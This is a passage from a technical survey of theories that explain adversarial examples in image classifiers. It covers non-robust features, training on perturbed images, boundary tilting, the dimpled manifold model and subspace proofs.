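In the experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack, averaged over target classes, was 3.5 to 3.8 times that of an untargeted one at 64 pixels. At 400 pixels the ratio fell to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, but it was 3.9 for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attributed this exception to perturbations so small that the ratio was sensitive to numerical error. Taking square roots, targeted changes at 400 pixels were 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones. The ratio of mean squared changes was higher for the hardest target class, up to about 6.5, but targeted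 attacks were still practical for every combination of original and target class.

The attacks thus followed the trend that the geometric theorems predict, even though the data appear to violate the theorems' assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concluded that geometry alone may not explain the weakness. They left open how much of it comes from the structure of real images and how much from the design of neural networks.

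## The view that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data

Photographs may contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to such patterns. A network that uses these patterns has learned something true about the data, because they help it label new photographs. An attacker reverses them while leaving intact the shapes and colours that people rely on. Most earlier explanations had treated adversarial examples as a side effect of high-dimensional inputs or of chance fluctuations in the training data.

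### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues call any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number a feature, after shifting and scaling it to have mean 0 and variance 1. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to anybody. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

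$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some clearly positive $\rho$ but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. In the earlier two-coordinate toy problem, both coordinates are equally useful once scaled to variance 1, but only the first is robustly useful.

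Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, with weights $w_\phi$, and train it on the simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label. If the two classes are equally common, the average loss is

$$-\sum_\phi w_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,\phi(x)\,].$$

This formula takes into account only a feature's usefulness. A positive weight on any useful feature lowers the loss, and if the weight vector has a fixed length, the best weights are proportional to usefulness. A tail or a pair of ears gets no extra weight for being visible to people. The logistic loss used in practice gives different weights, but it has no term for robustness or visibility either. Adversarial training does penalise fragile features, because it computes the loss after the attacker has reversed them.

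### One reliable feature and ten thousand weak ones

Four of the same researchers had already built a small model of this situation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is an independent normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

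With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one weak feature is hardly better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls three standard deviations short. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the average's mean to $-0.03y$, while the first feature moves only from 1 to 0.94.

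| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of one weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |

No cleverer rule can have both high accuracy and high robustness. After the attack, a positive example whose first feature is right looks exactly like an untouched negative example whose first feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer. Calling such inputs negative is correct for the untouched examples and wrong for the attacked ones. Because the first feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, each percentage point of ordinary error that a classifier accepts can gain it at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general bound: a classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

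$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate is therefore at most 19% robust, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% robust. More data would not help, since the bound concerns the distribution itself. When $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, minimising the ordinary population loss of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, provably gives more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the robust loss gives 95% for both accuracies.

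The attack adds up many small shifts, as in the linear explanation, but this model also gives a reason for the steep slope. A classifier can go from 95% to 99.87% accuracy only by using the weak features, which makes it sensitive to small shifts. This could explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradients grow during the last gains in test accuracy. The model also predicts that attacks will transfer, because every accurate classifier trained on this distribution has to use the weak features, and the same shift reverses those features for every classifier.

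Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. When they used ordinary training on only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label, the classifier was robust. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

People recognise photographs accurately without being fooled, so the reliable features of real images may not have a 5% error rate. Tsipras and colleagues reply to this objection that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, a network may get its accuracy from fragile patterns.

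### When the attacker and the data measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which fragile features come from the shape of the data. The two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. Maximum-likelihood training estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ term weights a change relative to how much the data vary in its direction, but the attacker's budget is measured in L2 length, which treats all directions alike.

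For example, let the first of two coordinates have means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the second have means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are the means divided by the variances, so the classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + 40x_2$. It is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by an L2 distance of 0.2 puts nearly all of the change into the second coordinate, where 0.2 is four standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 9.0%. The first coordinate alone would give 84.1% accuracy without an attack and 78.8% under one.

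Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the two measures of distance agree. They also worked out the effect of robust training in a slightly simplified version of the problem. It leaves the estimated mean unchanged and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

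where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows from zero as the budget increases. The classifier then behaves as if the data varied more than they do, especially in the directions where they vary least. With $1/\lambda = 0.5$, the weights in the example change from 1 and 40 to about 0.54 and 0.19. Accuracy is then 85.0% without an attack and 79.5% with one.

The same calculation suggests why perturbations look like noise. The ordinary classifier's gradient is at 83 degrees to the line between the two class means, so the best attack hardly moves an input towards a typical member of the other class. For the robust classifier, the angle is 13 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general, worst-case version of this improvement and linked it to Tsipras and colleagues' observation that the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

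### Taking the fragile patterns out of the training set

The main evidence that real photographs contain such features comes from experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the training method. They built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5. For an image $x$, write $g(x)$ for the activations in its last hidden layer, which are the features it uses to classify.
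2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change that second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to make its activations as close as possible to $g(x)$.
4. Add the result to the new training set with the label $y$.

Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image. That image's class is unrelated to $y$, so these features should not help predict $y$. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built a "non-robust" set in the same way, but using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

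| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" set | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust" set | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" set produced a network that withstood many attacks, although the set contained no attacked images. Fragility therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. Networks of other designs gave the same results, which is evidence against the possibility that the new images only encoded the first network's weights.

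The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.25, one network trained on the edited images had a robust accuracy of 77.33% on those images, 62.49% on new images edited in the same way, and 48.27% on normal test images. The first drop reflects imperfect generalisation, and the second reflects the difference between edited and normal images. The budgets were also small. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 and reported a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

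### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Pictures in the "non-robust" set look mostly like their random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to people, but a network trained on them still learned to classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly with small perturbations. For each training image, they chose a target class $t$, ran 100 steps of PGD within an L2 distance of 0.5 to make an ordinary network classify the image as $t$, and stored the perturbed image with the label $t$. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

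They chose the target class in two ways. In one set it was random, so what a person sees in the picture is unrelated to its label, though about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps the right label by chance. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog was labeled "horse". They did the same for Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad kinds of animal, with a budget of 3.

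| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A person who studied the random set would learn nothing about the classes, and a person who studied the next-class set would learn to call dogs frogs and get every test image wrong. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new network could learn to recognise them, but that would not help it classify unperturbed photographs. The simplest explanation is that the pattern the new network associated with "frog" also occurs in real pictures of frogs.

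The next-class set is a harder test than the random set because its visible content predicts the label perfectly during training but leads to the wrong answer on the test. In the random set, a perturbation might add a trace of visible evidence for the target class, which could help the network. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the next-class set still gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class on the list for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Those perturbations contained too little of the fragile patterns, so the new network learned from the visible content.

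The networks also did well on the new CIFAR-10 test images collected by Recht and colleagues, with 55% accuracy after training on the random set and 44% after training on the next-class set. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on peculiarities of the original test images.

If networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, a perturbation that reverses the patterns for one network should also fool others. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set. When the same designs were trained in the ordinary way, the first network's adversarial examples more often fooled those that had learned more from the next-class set. This correlation fits the theory, but it is based on only five designs. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example uses such patterns, and they cited Preetum Nakkiran's construction of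 some that do not.

### Proofs that a network can learn from perturbations

The first proof that this kind of learning can work came from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that are nearly at right angles to one another. By an earlier theorem, such a network answers with the sign of a linear score,

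$$s(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\,(x_n\cdot z), \qquad \lambda_n > 0 .$$

The direction that changes this score fastest is $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$. An adversarial perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images, with images from one class added and images from the other subtracted. This sum looks like noise because it overlays thousands of images, but it still contains information about the classes.

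Now train a second network on the perturbed images with random new labels $t_n$. Its answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n\cdot z)}{\sum_n\lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{s(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are again positive weights. The pictures themselves contribute the first fraction, in which the random labels largely cancel. The perturbations contribute the other one, which always favours the first network's answer. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all the training images, the perturbations' share is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. The second network then agrees with the first when $N$ is large. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and are nearly unrelated to the rest.

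CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For that many images of equal vector length, the theorem's condition on the training images requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/150,000. No set of 50,000 images with 3,072 values each can meet this condition. The theorem also covers only perturbations that shrink as the training set grows.

In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed the condition on the data. They assumed lazy training instead, in which a very wide network's weights barely move. A perturbation from one gradient step is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of dimensions and the training time grow. Training images similar to the attacked one get more weight. For a network trained only on the perturbations, with random labels, they derived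 a simplified score for each of the two networks and proved that the networks very probably agree on an input if

- the first network's simplified score is far enough from zero;
- the second network's simplified score is far enough from zero;
- the two scores have the same sign.

More dimensions always make these conditions easier to meet. More images, longer training and larger perturbations help only up to a point. The required width grows at least with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 9 million units before any constants, but in simulations with 100 input values, about 100 units were enough. Kumano and colleagues consider the restriction to two layers a limitation because their perturbations contain only raw training images, and deep networks probably respond to more abstract features.

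Both theorems show that a perturbation can pass on what the first network learned, whether or not that is a real pattern. In one experiment in the earlier paper, the training "images" were random noise with random labels, so there was nothing to learn except the labels. Kumano and colleagues attacked a network trained on them and added the perturbations to fresh noise. A second network trained on the result reproduced 99% of the original random labels, compared with 50% when they left the perturbations out. The case for real patterns therefore rests on tests with new, real images. In these tests, Kumano and colleagues' own networks reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on MNIST after training on perturbations towards random wrong classes. When they added the perturbations to noise instead of real images, accuracy was 27.9% on MNIST and no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

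### Why training prefers the fragile patterns

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, so training cannot produce one. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) instead studies data that both robust and fragile networks can classify accurately. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear. Many others contain a weak, non-robust feature, such as a trace of texture, that is about as faint as the noise. The attacker can swap the weak feature for that of another class but cannot remove the strong one.

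They proved that a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent on the ordinary loss mainly learns the weak feature, because that feature occurs in so many patches. Adversarial training suppresses the weak feature and strengthens the robust one. The result holds only if the weak feature is common enough that the sum of its strengths over all its patches, each raised to the third power or higher, is much larger than the same sum for the robust feature. If the robust feature is ten times as strong and fills one patch, the weak feature has to fill many more than 1,000. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) agreed with the theory, but the proof applies only to images built this way.

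Newer work extends the theory to transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, showed that a simplified one-layer transformer, trained adversarially on many tasks, can adapt robustly to new ones. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) compares the robust error of deeper versions with the lowest that any classifier could reach. Ordinary, non-adversarial pretraining cannot reach this optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples.

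*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition of a non-robust feature, which must indicate another class when perturbed rather than merely stop indicating the right one. On medical scans of organs, the input gradients of a robust network followed the anatomy more closely than those of an ordinary one.

Fragile patterns may also cause errors when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. A pattern can raise average accuracy and still mislead on some images, just as each weak feature in the model of Tsipras and colleagues is wrong almost half the time.

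## The view that decision boundaries pass close to the images

A network can also be sensitive to directions that carry no information about the label because its training images never vary along them. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all pixel arrays. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) starts from this "manifold hypothesis" and models each class as its own low-dimensional surface. Training determines how the decision boundary divides the images on these surfaces but constrains it little just off them. If the boundary runs close alongside a surface, a tiny step off that surface can cross the boundary and change the predicted label.

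Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that most of the variance in standard image datasets lies in a small fraction of the possible directions. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% and 153 account for 95%.

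Suppose a classifier computes the score $x + vz$, where $x$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $z$ is 0 in every training and test image. The loss is then the same for every $v$. With $v = 0$, an attacker has to move an image by a distance of 1 to reach the boundary, but with $v = 100$, changing $z$ by 0.01 is enough. Unlike the fragile coordinate in the earlier two-coordinate example, $z$ carries no information about the label. The starting weights, the regularisation (any penalty on large weights) and the training algorithm determine $v$, and the data do not affect it.

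### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this view as an alternative to the linear explanation. They argued that the worst-case shift in a linear score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score itself, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels wide, added a little noise and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 size of the change that caused 99% of test digits to be misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image width. The attacked digits therefore looked about equally altered at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

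They also built a high-dimensional problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the pixels in the left half and equal weights to those in the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a change with an L2 length of about 35. A person would also place the result between the two classes.

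This example shows that a linear classifier can operate in 10,000 dimensions without having adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin also claim that high dimension is not necessary for adversarial examples, but they have less support for this. Their evidence is a two-dimensional drawing of a tilted line that passes close to both classes, and the enlarged digits, which show only that extra pixels need not make the problem worse. They acknowledge that random noise would often cross the line in the drawing too. A boundary that is close to the images but that random noise rarely crosses does require many dimensions.

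They measure tilt as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. When the boundary passes midway between the means, its distance from each is proportional to the cosine of this angle. At 81 degrees, the distance is 16% of what it would be without tilt. The cost in accuracy depends on how much the data vary in the direction of the tilt. If the data follow a normal distribution with variance $v_z$ in that direction and $v_\perp$ in the direction the classifier otherwise uses, tilting the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the labels of a share

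$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_2\Big)-\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_1\Big)\right]$$

of the images. With variances of 1 and one millionth, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but can bring the boundary about six times closer to the class means. With no variance in the direction of the tilt, no labels change.

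Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new images. With a suitable penalty, a support vector machine's boundary tilted by only 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the machine fitted every training image, including the noise, and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were then barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

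On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in steps raised the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties, and the weakest penalties tilted the boundary towards directions of low variance. Regularisation helped only when the classifier worked on raw pixel values. After whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales every direction to the same variance, changes of length around $10^{-18}$ could fool a classifier with only 1.5% error.

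Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt that raises accuracy from tilt that only fits noise, and they suspect that deep networks suffer from the second kind. Fitting noise does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The noise differs from one training set to the next, but networks trained on separate halves of MNIST shared some adversarial examples, and a single universal perturbation works on several network designs. Overfitting also cannot explain the adversarial examples that Gilmer and colleagues found for a network that made no errors on new random points from concentric spheres.

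Tilt of either kind would explain why adversarial training makes perturbations look more like real differences between classes. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient, which is at right angles to the boundary, would then lie along the image manifold. In the two-class calculation by Ilyas and colleagues, robust training has the same effect on perturbations because it reduces the weight on low-variance directions.

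### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the picture to curved boundaries. They illustrate it with images as red and blue points on a flat sheet at half height in a cube. In their experiments, the trained network's boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

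They describe training as two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, the boundary quickly moves towards the image manifold. If it starts above the sheet, all the images beneath it get the same label. The wrongly labelled ones pull the boundary down, and the correctly labelled ones exert almost no pull. A boundary that starts below the sheet moves up for the same reason.
2. In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, the boundary forms shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side.

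Shallow bulges are enough because the network's score changes very steeply at right angles to the manifold. An image can therefore lie very close to the boundary and still be classified confidently, and the boundary need not bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. The same steepness lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny change. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from all real images, including those of the target class.

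Shamir and colleagues saw both phases when they trained two-layer networks on points lying on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three dimensions. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they could track only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but any theory in which training steepens the score near the images predicts the same fall.

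In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary then has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images, which makes training harder and can lower accuracy. Once the dimples are deep enough, the shortest path from an image across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, which would explain why perturbations for robust networks resemble the target class.

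Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric account of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed images with the wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cat pictures and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamole pictures. The attack moves each cat picture down by $2\varepsilon$ and relabels it "guacamole", and moves each guacamole picture up by $2\varepsilon$ and relabels it "cat". To separate these shifted images, a second network needs roughly the same boundary as the first, so it labels the original pictures correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider this account compatible with the idea of non-robust features. They do not explain why perturbations transfer between networks, but hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

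### Attacks confined to the manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Varying each number slightly gives the directions in which the reconstruction can change. There were 16 such directions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, where the autoencoder handled only goldfish and white sharks. They then ran PGD with no restriction, with changes confined to these directions, and with changes confined to the directions at right angles to them.

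When an attack stayed on the manifold, the changes made visual sense. A plane became more like a bird, with recoloured and shortened wings. But these changes had to be about four to six times as long as those in unrestricted attacks, while the changes in attacks that stayed off the manifold were barely longer. Shamir and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are fragile mainly off the manifold.

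Confining an attack to a few directions weakens it, whichever directions they are. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined PGD to randomly chosen subspaces. An attack restricted to $k$ of $n$ dimensions needed an L2 perturbation budget about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times that of an unrestricted attack to succeed equally often, as it would against a linear classifier. The last column of the table applies this rule to the distances that Shamir and colleagues measured for unrestricted attacks.

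| Images | Unrestricted attack | Off the manifold | On the manifold | Expected in a random subspace as small as the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

The MNIST and ImageNet networks were easier to fool along the manifold than chance would predict. Only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool there, by about a quarter. The gap between the two kinds of attack therefore comes mostly from the small number of directions on the manifold. Keeping an attack off the manifold removes only 2 to 4% of the directions, so it would make little difference.

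The angles of the unrestricted perturbations are no stronger as evidence. On MNIST, the adversarial perturbations had about 7% of their squared length along the 16-dimensional manifold, compared with about 2% for a random vector. On ImageNet, they had 3.3%, compared with 2.4%. The perturbations were closer to a right angle with the manifold than random vectors only on CIFAR-10, where they had 3.2%, compared with 4.2%. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it, but that does not explain the ImageNet result.

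The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only coarsely. For CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of a successful perturbation (0.30). The paper's reported mean squared error implies a smaller distance, about 0.55 if the error is per pixel value, but that is still larger than the perturbation. With errors this large, the autoencoder may not identify which tiny changes move an image off the true manifold.

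Low-dimensional data cannot be the only cause of the weakness either. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a classifier of concentric spheres and found errors close to the original points without leaving the data manifold.

### Proofs for data in a flat subspace

Melamed and colleagues proved part of the picture for images that lie exactly in a flat subspace. They studied a network with $m$ hidden units,

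$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The input has $d$ dimensions, and the data leave $\ell$ of them unused. The weights $w_i$ start as random normal values with variance $1/d$, and training changes only these. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.

Every step of gradient descent changes $w_i$ by adding or subtracting multiples of training images. It therefore cannot change the part of $w_i$ that is at right angles to all of them. That part keeps its random starting value, with a squared length of about $\ell/d$. At an image that switches on $k$ hidden units, the gradient in the unused directions is a sum of $k$ such leftovers, each multiplied by $\pm1/\sqrt{m}$. Because the leftovers are independent, their squared lengths roughly add up, which gives $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem guarantees that the gradient's length in these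 directions is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in 216 dimensions and half the units were active, this would be 0.48, however long training lasted.

A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since the function could flatten out a short distance away. A second theorem therefore constructs a change in the unused directions that flips the answer. Its length is at most

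$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units that push against the current answer. The change follows the same line for every image, forwards for one class and backwards for the other, so it is close to a universal perturbation. The fewer dimensions the data fill, the shorter the change can be.

This proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With 3,072 dimensions and 216 in use, the network can have at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their technique. The perturbation's length also depends on the network's output, which they estimate is at most of order $(\log d)^2$ for images near the margin, since training nearly stops once the outputs are large. This is small compared with the length of an image, $\sqrt d$, only when $d$ is very large. For 3,072 dimensions, $(\log d)^2$ is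 about 64 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

The proof also suggests two remedies. One is to use smaller starting weights, which leaves smaller leftover weights in the unused directions. The other is to penalize the squared weights. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step of size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 78,200 steps (200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128) would make them about 50 times smaller. In an experiment with MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in the unused directions but hardly at all within the 32. The proof is also consistent with Tanay and Griffin's observation that their support vector machines never tilted along directions with no variance. A support vector machine has no random starting weights, and its penalty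 discourages weights that do not improve the fit.

Real photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so training can change the weights in those directions, though perhaps very slowly. For a squared loss, gradient descent needs about 10,000 times as many steps in a direction with one ten-thousandth of the variance. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) attributes fragility to this slowness. If two classes overlap in the high-variance directions and only a low-variance feature separates them, the best classifier relies on that feature and is robust, but training usually stops before reaching it. If so, longer training should improve robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that longer training made networks much less robust on CIFAR-10, but even that training may have ended long before the weights converged in the low-variance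 directions.

Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues study the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class, rather than the shape of the data. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all inputs, natural or not, that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if this region extends in almost every direction, any image will be close to it, whatever the image shows.

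Each sample starts as an image of uniform random noise. Gradient ascent raises the probability of the chosen class, clipping pixel values to their legal range, until the confidence passes 90%. From up to a million such samples they estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The first is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th main direction. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of pixel values if the variance is the same in every direction. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. This method needs exponentially many samples, so for large regions it gives only a lower bound.

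For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural images of a class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio of a class region | Participation ratio of natural images |
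|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

A simplified model connects dimension with distance. If the class region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the $D$-dimensional cube, its expected squared distance from a random point is about

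$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the part of the distance along directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks steadily as $d$ grows. The second is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions. For $D = 3{,}072$ and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula itself gives about 11 in the second case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

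The radii matter as much as the dimension. If $R$ is close to zero, the formula gives $D/6$, or 512, for every value of $d$, so a small region can have full dimension and still be far from almost everything. The distances in the model are also too long to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a change of length 7.1, about four times the longest that a budget of 8/255 allows.

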